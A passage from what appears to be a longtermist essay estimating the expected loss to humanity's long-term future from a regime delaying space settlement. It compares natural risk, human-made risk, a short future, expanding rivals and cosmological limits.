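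| Humanity's time is short | 30,000 years left | 0.00003% with a billion years left |
| Rivals are expanding towards us | borders within 45,000 light years | 0.0002% if we meet in 200 million years |

Prolonged natural risk is the most plausible of these, at least if the regime keeps everyone on Earth, but the loss is only a few parts in 10,000. Prolonged human-made risk is more doubtful because settling space may not protect anyone from it, but it could lead to the loss of a large share of the future. A short future is quite possible, but the expected loss is large only for someone who is almost certain of it. Rivals close enough to matter are the least likely. A cosmological end date would have to be within roughly 100,000 years to have a similar effect. A regime that never ends would lose far more, but the loss would no longer come from delay.

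Human-made risk therefore deserves the most attention. If there is a 10% chance that settlement would have ended a danger of 1% per century, the expected loss from the stall is about 0.3%, some 30,000 times the loss from galaxies and starlight. That loss would disappear if the regime eliminated the danger while it ruled, and would at least double if the regime doubled the danger.
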